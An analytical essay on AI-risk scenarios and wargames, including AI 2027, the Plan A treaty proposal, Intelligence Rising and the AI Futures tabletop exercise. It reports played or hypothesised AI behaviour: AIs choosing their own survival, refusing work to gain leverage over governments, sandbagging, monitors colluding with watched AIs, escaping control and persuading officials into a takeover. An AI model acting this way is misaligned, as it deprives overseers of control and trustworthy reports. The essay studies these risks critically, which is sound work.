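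The two countries first take joint control of new chips. This is the easier step, because only a handful of companies can design or make them, all in the United States, China or countries close to one of them. The governments then track down existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can watch the other's work. Preparing the monitoring equipment would take a year or two. The team expects to find 98.5 per cent of the chips.

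In an interview for *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes four principles:

- AI research continues, but governments forbid the runaway progress that could follow if AI systems took over the research.
- Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, although customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in several countries reach about the same level, so that nobody has a large lead.
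- If the agreement collapses, the rivals can destroy the computing power added since it began.

The last principle is a response to a criticism by Tom Davidson, discussed in *Additional research for Plan A*. Davidson argues that the plan piles up "dry tinder", because the world keeps building data centres that companies could use for dangerous research as soon as the rules broke down. Kokotajlo thinks the companies might then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as at the start. Each country would therefore give its rival a switch that could disable its new data centres, or build them abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival could destroy them there without killing anyone or attacking the other's territory. The switches would need very good protection, because an AI that gained control of them could do great damage.

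AI keeps improving for most of the plan, although Semafor and others have called it a pause. The two countries raise a shared limit on AI abilities until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. This halt can last beyond 2040, the scenario's date for superintelligence, if alignment is still unsolved.

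This arrangement would remove much of the leverage that AIs have in the race ending. Any country could shut down a suspect system without losing a race, and the world would have several comparable systems to choose from. However, the monitors are useful only if they don't conspire with the AIs they watch, as Agent-4 and Deep-1 do in the earlier scenario. The plan also allows for bargaining with an AI that escapes or comes close to escaping, which might avoid a fight but gives other AIs some reason to try to escape. Around 2040, governments hand control of nuclear weapons to AIs they believe to be fully aligned. By then they have had only about five years to test that belief with AIs at the level of the best human experts, and a mistake would be as serious as in *AI 2027*.

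#### Could one side cheat?

*Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence, if it began a year before the deal. The range covers 80 per cent of the possibilities considered. If China had 12 per cent of the world total, as it does in 2026 in *AI 2027*, the upper figure would be more than a tenth of its computing power. A secret project could still do little compared with the supervised ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Plan A team thinks a hidden 1.5 per cent would take more than a decade to produce runaway progress.

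That estimate assumes that powerful AI will still need enormous numbers of chips. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* objected that the computing power in the team's median estimate for a secret project, equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, might be enough to simulate more than a million human brains. If someone discovered how to make AI as efficient as a brain, a cheat might need only a hidden site. The team replied that the figure does not account for the chance of detection, and that the plan deliberately slows the search for better algorithms because secret projects can copy ideas more easily than they can obtain chips.

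Another reader, in the discussion of *AI 2040*, wanted to go further and stop researchers from publishing at all, because open research would spread a dangerous discovery to everyone. The AI Futures Project answered that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A commenter added that if only Chinese and American officials knew about an efficient method, each government could run it secretly, and the agreement would hold only if both were too frightened to do so. Openness and secrecy both seem to fail if powerful AI needs little hardware, so Plan A depends heavily on efficient methods arriving late. Its authors call a much longer halt, Plan S, a serious alternative that might even be better.

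The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time for political reasons. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to finish within a decade or two. A plan that needs two governments to cooperate for 14 years requires a longer commitment than any team in Intelligence Rising could make, since the game covers only about a decade.

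#### How likely is it?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it happened, he thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. He recommends the plan because he considers the alternatives worse. He judges them worse because he expects that AI research will probably be fully automated by the end of 2028 and doubts that people will solve alignment in time without a slowdown. A reader who expects slower progress has less reason to accept rival auditors in every large data centre.

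Kokotajlo also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress and would slow down with it. If he is right, the committee in *AI 2027* overestimates the danger of pausing alone. However, the effect would last only until China caught up, because it would then have no American advances left to follow. A unilateral slowdown could give diplomats time to negotiate a treaty, but it could not replace one for long.

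### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but these cover much less than Plan A requires. After President Trump's summit with President Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

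An incident channel addresses false attribution, and resembles what the players in Robot Insurgency wished their government had. After an intrusion by an AI, officials could quickly tell the other side what they knew. They could also lie, and without inspections the other side would have no way to find out. The channel also doesn't reduce what a country would lose by pausing, because it doesn't require either country to slow down.

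The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on the risks of rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures for a possible later agreement. This would not commit either country to a limit. But monitoring equipment takes a year or two to develop, so governments that wait for a crisis to start would have to negotiate without it, much as the teams in Intelligence Rising do on their last turn.

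## What players and facilitators say they learned

People who take part in these games report three sorts of lesson. Many feel a stronger sense of urgency afterwards. Some notice that their government has no plan for such a crisis, or that nobody has the authority to act. Players also form beliefs about what an advanced AI would do. Games give the best support to claims about missing plans, because anyone can check afterwards whether a plan exists. A game can't justify the urgency it creates, because its designers decide how fast events move. Games are weakest as evidence about how an AI would behave, because the AI's moves in the game always come from a person, a script or a dice roll.

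### The AI Futures Project's exercise

Most of the stories about playing a misaligned AI come from the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise. According to the group's *About Us* page, play begins in April 2027 of its *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen the weights and runs its own copy. The group considers this the last moment when the scenario feels anything like a robust prediction. It expects governments to do little before then and to consider extreme measures afterwards.

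A session takes about four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Each 30-minute round represents a few months, and AI improves at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice for a local session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a newer version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. The roles are the American government, China, the press and public, the AIs themselves, and the leaders and safety team of a leading AI company. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else, rules on disputed actions and rolls dice when the result is uncertain.

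Players are told to act as the real person or institution would, given their knowledge and goals. This avoids the incentive to race that Intelligence Rising's victory conditions create, but it makes the exercise depend more on what players think is realistic. If all the players have read *AI 2027*, which the Montréal notice recommends, their sense of what is realistic may come from the same source as the scenario.

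The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Its players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most sessions end with superintelligence. All of them have cyberattacks, though this is not much of a finding because the story opens just after one. Some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. In some sessions, the governments do so little that the leading company ends up with the power.

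### A person in the role of the AI

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in a 2025 session with about a dozen people. Other players took the roles of the President and the President's chief of staff, and one represented the whole field of AI safety. A dice roll determined the AI's goals, and the result was bad for the humans. Adler's AI was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if it had to pick one.

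Dice decide whether the AI is misaligned, so the number of sessions with a misaligned AI is not evidence about real systems. If the dice made the AI misaligned two times out of three, about 20 of 30 sessions would have a misaligned AI no matter how hard alignment turned out to be. The sessions can only show what people do once the AI has its goals.

Adler also points out that he is not a superintelligence, and that a real one's plans would probably all be better than his. But a win for the AI player does not show that a real AI could do at least as well, because a human player has advantages that a real AI might lack. The player can describe a plan in two sentences and have the facilitator accept it, when the real plan would need hundreds of steps, any of which might fail or attract attention. The player also understands the politics among the other players well from the start.

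### A cautious America and a cautious China

One participant has played two versions of the exercise. In the game mentioned earlier, a competent and worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other version, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one and considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

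The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence over other countries. China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. China also had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear its own AI.

Some invented numbers show why it matters so much which side is worried. Suppose the future is worth 1 to whoever controls it, the United States would win a race with probability 0.8, and AI developed under a treaty would be safe with probability 0.95.

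| | Value of racing to the United States | Value of an equal share under a treaty | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks racing is safe with probability 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | Accept |
| It thinks racing is as safe as a treaty | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | Refuse |

China has only a 0.2 chance of winning, so it would accept an equal share in either case. It would have to offer an unworried American government more than 80 per cent of the future to secure a deal. A worried China might offer that much, because racing is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to it, while a 15 per cent share under a treaty is worth about 0.14. But a Chinese government that refuses to live under American dominance can't make this offer. In this example, the rivalry blocks a deal that would leave both sides better off by their own estimates, even though neither side deceives the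 other.

Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early, and he wanted to try the game again. The participant noted that play began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Both explanations are plausible, and a single session can't distinguish between them. The game is therefore poor evidence that China could offer nothing, though it is a good reason to ask what China could offer.

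#### Persuasion and missed warnings

In "Optimal China", the AIs gained effective control of the world by persuasion, before they were superhuman at it. Once the AIs were capable enough, everyone who mattered needed an AI adviser to keep up with everyone else, and the AIs used every conflict between people to advance their own goals. Some of the people they influenced then rewrote the rules the AIs were meant to follow. Even an AI that obeys its rules and accepts correction can become dangerous if it first persuades people to change those rules.

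The participant was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as they are in these games. A tabletop exercise is badly suited to testing this, because someone in the room has to decide whether an official has changed his or her mind, and no one measures how hard it would have been to persuade that official.

The AI in this session wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed. Researchers can check whether any of the tests that real companies use would catch a system that seeks influence by permissible means. The participant believes that good tests for this do not yet exist, because it is hard to build a convincing test situation.

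At one point missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan more important. If existing chips amounted to 50 months of Taiwanese production, for example, each new month would add 2 per cent to the stock. If four fifths of those chips were destroyed, each month would add 10 per cent. An attack meant to slow the race could give both countries a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan. This lesson is more reliable than the one about persuasion because the arithmetic holds whether or not the players behaved realistically.

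### AIs that held back

In another AI Futures session, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to start a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 solves this problem in about a month. The players in this session assumed the AIs could not solve it, so the session did not follow the usual plot.

Players and readers who discussed the episode disagreed about how far it generalises. One argument was that competition could push AIs forward as it does companies, because an AI that refuses to build its successor may expect another company's AI to go ahead. Companies also select systems that are good at AI research, and such systems may tend to believe whatever keeps the research going, including that their alignment methods will work. A counterargument was that people race partly because they are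 unsure the danger is real. AIs might settle that question as they become more capable, and might also find it easier to coordinate. Another objection was that the refusal makes sense only while alignment is too difficult for the AIs. A slightly more capable AI might solve it and have no reason to wait.

The opposite misunderstanding occurred in a session where the Western countries' AI was aligned but the other players did not know it. Whenever Western governments tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The other players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the person playing the AI said they had been aiming for a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

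In a third session, the American AI stopped contributing to research after the Trump administration took over the company, and demanded that the AI companies put people it trusted in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress, so its refusal did not necessarily mean the United States would lose the race. The rivalry with China gave this AI leverage over its own government, whatever its motives, because each week it refused to work could shrink the American lead. A player from a similar session, in which the AI was aligned but distrusted the company's leaders, thought the game was unrealistic because it had begun with an optimistic mix of goals.

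These stories show why it is risky to infer an AI's goals from its willingness to work. A misaligned AI refused out of self-interest to build a successor, and an aligned one hid its abilities out of concern for people. Officials who saw only the refusal could not have told which AI was misaligned. The stories do not show that either kind of refusal is likely, since in each case a person thought of it and found it interesting to play.

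### Intelligence Rising in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* gives an outsider's view of a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris. The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers, and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated. An hour into the game, in a simulated 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

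Breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027, but no team spent any of its resources that turn on safety research. Gruetzemacher warned the players that a catastrophe was only a matter of time in these conditions, and that cooperation might give the world a chance. The players distrusted one another and kept racing. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and killed everyone with new nanotechnology.

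The warning is the most interesting part of this account. The person who would decide the players' fate had just described the danger to them, so they can't have overlooked it. No deploying team in the 43 earlier games accepted the offer to wait either. But the session doesn't show whether the model's escape was plausible. TIME points out that the game's rules assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and that the results have little to do with reality if those assumptions are wrong.

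Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The session may well have achieved this, but the designers chose the game's fast pace partly for convenience. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that when technology advances quickly, world politics stays fairly familiar until the end of the game.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME about a similar exercise inside government. In 2022 he started a planning process in which officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room, tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves in an AI race, and played them against each other. Sullivan grew more concerned about catastrophic risks while in office, and now argues that winning the race requires safety. The details are classified and he would not say how the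 exercises ended, so outsiders can't tell whether they contributed to this change.

### How the facilitators changed their minds

Facilitators who run a game many times may learn more from it than someone who plays it once. In the preprint of their study of 43 games, Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) report that the facilitators became more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese lead, as long as other states could keep their autonomy.

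Both changes are consistent with the attacks they had seen runners-up make on leaders. A promise of autonomy gives the runner-up less reason to attack, whether the leader is China or the United States.

The effect on a decision to pause could be large. In the earlier example, the committee voting on Agent-4 should pause at an enmity of 0.5 if the chance of losing the lead is below about 42 per cent. If a promise of autonomy lowered its enmity to 0.2, that threshold would rise to about 64 per cent. The committee would be much more willing to examine its AI, even though it had learned nothing new about it.

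However, the promise has to be believable, and the game can't show that a Chinese or American government would keep it. If the mostly Western players played China as more cooperative than its government would be, the facilitators may have become too relaxed about a Chinese lead.

They also came to doubt that informing or lobbying people would make much difference. They now think it matters more to change the incentives of governments and companies, and to find out who influences the most powerful people. This fits what happened in Paris, where an explicit warning had no effect. They want governments to form their own technical view of AI, independent of company lobbyists, and they support rules requiring companies to tell at least government officials what they are doing.

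#### What they think the players learned

Gruetzemacher and colleagues were surprised by how much a few hours of play could change players' beliefs. The game let people discuss ideas that might seem too speculative at work, and showed them a series of steps from the present to a very different future. Players learned how easily their plans could fail because of other people's goals, and became more aware of how important cybersecurity and computing power are. Playing someone else's role helped them better understand that person's constraints.

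In early turns, especially before the release of ChatGPT, players mostly discussed privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. In later turns they talked more about catastrophe. The facilitators see this as evidence that the game broadens players' views, and they may be right. But the technology tree leads to radically transformative AI whatever the players believe, and players who are about to deploy such a system will naturally discuss catastrophe. Their discussion during the game therefore doesn't show what they worry about afterward.

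In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting halfway through. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that this could reflect a player's existing opinions or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. These teams often helped but could not guarantee a good outcome.

Players often refused to believe that one company could become rich enough to take control of the future. The facilitators allow that the players might be right about how markets work, but they also suspect a failure of imagination, and point to the power of the East India Company in the eighteenth century. Such disagreements are a problem for any game meant both to explore the future and to raise awareness of a danger. When players reject an assumption, the designers can treat the objection as useful criticism or as a misconception to correct, and they can't tell from the game alone which it is.

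### What officials found missing

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila published *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a two-turn crisis. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but this did not help against the new model, which anyone could download.

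The officials in the exercises had several problems that a government facing a misaligned AI would also have. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Neither model had goals of its own, so the exercises are not evidence about misaligned AI.

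The government had publicly supported FlowGPT's developer and funded some of its work. Ministers would have had to admit a failure and damage what they regarded as a strategic asset to act against the company. This gives a developer leverage even without a foreign rival. Ministers would find it even harder to act if they also believed that China would benefit from the company's troubles.

The officials wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, regular reviews of cyber defences and independent experts who could test AI models. They also wanted developers to share more information, which governments could require in return for funding or contracts. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. They saw international cooperation as necessary but too slow to arrange during the crisis. They also discussed whether to share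 intelligence only with close allies or with potential adversaries too. The Americans in Robot Insurgency had also wished that a channel to Beijing already existed.

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held an exercise in Washington, which it describes in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). The players began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Later reports described signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had reached AGI. The roles included the CIA, the State Department and China, so the American players had a Chinese counterpart to deal with, unlike the players in RAND's Cyber Surprise.

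This combination is difficult because each report changes how the others should be read. If China has AGI, the trouble at the American company might be Chinese sabotage, and shutting down the company's AI might be exactly what Beijing wants. If the American AI is out of control, it might have produced the report about China. The players had to verify the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and work across departments with different priorities. Afterwards one attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations, and he doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all.

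The attendees came from a symposium for people in government, industry, universities and think tanks, and a government may have plans that such people have never seen. But an official with the right clearance could quickly confirm or refute both Huang's claim and the European officials' complaint about infrastructure, whereas no one can check in this way whether an AI would hide its abilities or persuade a president.

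These requests still call for some scepticism, because participants in such exercises are asked what would have helped and will always produce a list. The list also depends on the scenario, so a plan that would have worked against FlowGPT might be useless against a different threat. Requests that recur in very different scenarios deserve more weight. Independent technical expertise is a good candidate, since the European officials wanted it for a crisis caused by criminals and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising want it for a race between states.

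*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a forum post by a player in another game, describes a group that got international cooperation and still lost. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials. When the AI openly went rogue, governments around the world took a few months to unplug all the servers, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

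The players' defeat was mostly a forecast they made together, and another group might have been more hopeful about a world that had already united against the AI. The delay in shutting down data centres is easier to investigate, because governments could work out how long it would take to shut down the large ones in their countries, and could practise doing it. If it would take months, they have a serious problem whatever a rogue AI would do in that time.

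### Does anyone measure what players learn?

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say their account of how the game affects players is based on impressions they formed during the games and immediately afterwards. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and Avin announced a separate evaluation by Mani and colleagues. According to the version of the study published in *Futures* in February 2025, this evaluation uses surveys and interviews and will appear in due course. It does not seem to have appeared by October 2026, and no other before-and-after measurement of players in these games has come to light.

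The organisers' other statements are weaker still. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* says that reviews of the AI Futures exercise have been positive and that people found it useful for working out how they expect AI to develop. But people who spend four hours on a game about AI are likely to be interested already, and those who disliked it may not have written a review. The 2024 *Trustees' Report* of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs Intelligence Rising, lists better decisions by decision-makers among its long-term aims, but enjoyment and good reviews are little evidence that a game achieves this.

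Organisers could test the games' effect without much difficulty by asking players the same questions before the game, just after it and six months later, and comparing them with similar people who had only read a summary of the story. If answers were on a scale from 0 to 100 and individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change among 12 players, as in Paris, would be uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. With 400 players, roughly as many as took part in the 43 games, it would be uncertain by about 2. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger because people in the same session influence one another, but the series was big enough to detect a moderate effect.

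A large and lasting change in opinion would not prove that players had learned something true, because a persuasive game with false assumptions could have the same effect. Organisers should therefore include some questions whose answers everyone can check within a year or two. For example, they could ask players how likely a leading company is to delay a model for safety reasons. Someone who concluded from Intelligence Rising that no company would ever do this would have been proved wrong by autumn 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

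The AI Futures Project hopes that millions of people will eventually play an online version of its exercise, in which language models could take the other roles. The online version could easily ask every player such questions. It could also run the same situation thousands of times with small changes, such as a longer American lead or a bolder China. But if a language model played the misaligned AI, stories about rogue AI in its training data might strongly influence its choices, and players might mistake those choices for evidence of how a real misaligned AI would act.

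## Which assumptions decide the endings

Designers set some assumptions before play begins, and changing one could alter the ending more than anything the players do. For example, a game that starts nine months before superintelligence leaves little time for diplomacy, and a story in which the AI was always loyal would have no takeover. The table shows who or what determines the five assumptions that most influence the endings.

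| | *AI 2027* | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise | RAND's crisis discussions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Radically transformative AI within about a decade | Same pace as *AI 2027* | A crisis 12 to 18 months ahead |
| Advantage of arriving first | Authors | Victory conditions | Players and facilitator | Players' own opinions |
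| Whether the AI is misaligned | Authors | Dice | Dice | Script |
| The AI's unity and skill | Authors | Facilitator | One player | Script |
| Conduct of governments | Authors | Players | Players | Players for the United States, script for China |

### How fast AI improves

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began. He adds that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine, even if some are improbable.

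In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project estimates that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65 per cent of the pace it had predicted, and considers most of its qualitative predictions on schedule.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
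| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over the others | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 per cent figure comes from averaging by category, which the AI Futures Project preferred. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The poor result on SWE-bench Verified may also be weaker evidence about AI progress than it seems. The score started at 72 per cent and rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points forecast. But when OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed, it found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct answers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

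At 65 per cent of the original pace, the scenario's year of rapid progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the scenario, the leading company reaches 55 billion dollars in annualised revenue and a valuation of 2.5 trillion dollars that year. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's recurring revenue near 70 billion dollars, while Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking funds at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion. Revenue may be ahead of the scenario, though the valuation is far below it. Another forecast is that at the end of 2026, AI will succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks that take a person three working weeks. This may be impossible to check, because METR, which makes these measurements,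 considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

How fast events move compared with how fast people can act matters more than when they happen. A delay of a year or two would not change the plot by itself, since a committee voting on Agent-4 in 2029 would face the same dilemma. If the story ran at 65 per cent of its pace, DeepCent would be about three months behind instead of two. An investigation that took people ten weeks would then use up only part of the lead, whereas in the original story it would use up all of it. If the same developments took ten years, governments would have time to build monitoring equipment and negotiate, and several elections would take place.

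Intelligence Rising also assumes rapid progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the designers set a faster pace than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that AI might advance faster than they had expected. To the designers' dismay, that pace proved surprisingly accurate through 2024. This partly supports the game's early turns, but its last turns involve technology that nobody has built.

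#### The case for slower and more ordinary change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Organisations change their habits slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. People would then have time to find faults and would keep control of the most important decisions.

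The objection affects the later part of the race ending more than the early part. Agent-4 needs hardly any adoption, because it works inside the company that built it and can corrupt its successor before the public has heard of either. Agent-5 needs generals, regulators, investors and factory workers to change how they work within months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about institutions, OpenBrain could still lose control of its research, but the AI would have to wait much longer for an industrial base.

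Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic of the scenario predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027, and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools supported such doubts, because open-source developers took longer with the tools than without them. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project notes that this implies much less than a doubling in the speed of research as a whole, because research also needs computing time.

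By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so they are weak evidence of how much faster research has become. They still make the critic's first prediction look less likely to be right. The second prediction is already hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face.

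Better test scores may not settle the argument about when human-level AI will arrive, because both sides could see them as confirming their view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. But someone who believes that benchmarks measure little of what matters can expect fast gains and still think human-level AI is far away. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company.

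### Whether the first to arrive wins for good

A government has much less reason to run risks for first place if second place is nearly as good. First place is extremely valuable in both *AI 2027*, where the leading AI soon outclasses everything else, and the game Intelligence Rising, where a team can win outright by building up enough power. In RAND's Two Moonshots, the players decide for themselves how much first place is worth, so the sessions offer direct evidence of how that judgment affects the advice they give.

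The six groups of players faced a Chinese crash programme to reach AGI and an American company that claimed to have it already. Predd and colleagues report that players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended more aggressive action, which the government could have taken only by bypassing its usual procedures. Players' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely.

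Players who feared China more than they feared AI wanted to slow Chinese progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone received the same briefing, so the different advice must have come from what they already believed or came to believe during the discussion.

This doesn't prove that the belief caused the advice, because distrust of China could lead a player both to expect the winner to dominate and to favour tough measures. RAND could test this by telling half of the groups, chosen at random, that experts expect any advantage to disappear within six months. If those groups gave milder advice than the rest, the belief would be at least part of the cause.

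The players also disagreed about what AGI was, which affected how much time they thought they had. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such a system would provide a lasting advantage. They could not check China's 12-month schedule or the American company's claim, and the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

With the invented numbers for the vote on Agent-4, the decision to pause depends heavily on the value of first place. If losing the lead to a safe Chinese AI means losing half of what is at stake, the committee should pause when the chance of losing the lead is below about 42 per cent. If it means losing only a tenth, the limit rises to about 78 per cent, even if the assumptions about the AI and China's progress stay the same.

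In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage drives an all-out race, and that such a race endangers the United States. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can recover from an attack and can live with a rival reaching AGI first has less reason to strike early.

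So far, leads in AI have been short, and no company has used one to shut the others out. People who expect a decisive advantage can answer that it would appear only once AI did most of the research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AIs are speeding up research 25-fold by August 2027, so two months of work would equal more than four years at the old speed. The short leads of 2025 and 2026 don't refute this argument, because no company's research has sped up nearly that much. But they do show that a government would be relying on a forecast if it treated today's lead as permanent.

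### How likely a system is to be misaligned

None of the exercises provides evidence about how often advanced AI will be misaligned, because misalignment in them is either written in advance or decided by a dice roll. If every system were aligned, the rivals could still steal from each other and go to war, but no AI would be trying to benefit from the conflict.

The probability that the AI is safe also affects whether racing is foolish. In the vote example, Agent-4 was safe with probability 0.7, and an investigation raised this to 0.95. If Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI were instead each safe with probability 0.95, and an investigation would raise Agent-4's figure to 0.97, then at an enmity of 0.5 the committee should pause only if its chance of losing the lead is below about 4 per cent. A player who races may therefore be reasoning soundly from the belief that the AI is probably safe.

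*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests for abilities and tendencies that could contribute to a loss of control. It scores each study on whether the test measures the property it is supposed to measure, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the test. The review concludes that this evidence makes loss of control from current and near-term models only weakly plausible. Some models may have some of the relevant properties, but stronger and more consistent results are needed.

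The review attributes this finding to immature tests and warns against concluding that the risk is low. People who think misalignment is very likely and people who think it is rare could both accept the review without changing their minds much, so it doesn't support any particular odds for the dice roll.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was misalignment in the broad sense. Agent-4's misalignment is more dangerous, because it keeps the same goals for months and hides them from its developers, knowing they would object. None of the investigations described here found an AI that did this.

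### Whether the AI is united and competent

Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, and the plot of *AI 2027* requires all of them to keep a secret. Suppose that each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the plan away, and that the copies act independently. The chance that they all keep the secret is then about 5 per cent. If all the copies always make the same decision, the chance is 99.999 per cent. Real copies of a model would presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, since they have the same training but see different things.

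The slowdown ending depends on this too. Once researchers isolate older copies of Agent-4, the copies contradict one another and the conspiracy collapses. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one person usually speaks for the AI, so its copies can't misunderstand or disagree with one another. A facilitator could give several people the role, let them talk only through channels that the other players might discover, and see how often the plan survived.

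The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face organised without instructions, which makes a conspiracy among copies of an AI more believable than it was in 2025. But about 500 others took no part, and a single witness from such a group would be enough for an investigator.

The AI also has to be good at many things that nobody has seen an AI do, such as deceiving experts for years, planning an industrial revolution, negotiating with a rival AI and judging when to strike. In the scenario with several companies, the misaligned AIs put their chance of winning a war at 10 per cent and bargain instead. A small change in the AI's assumed strength can therefore change the ending from extinction to a settlement.

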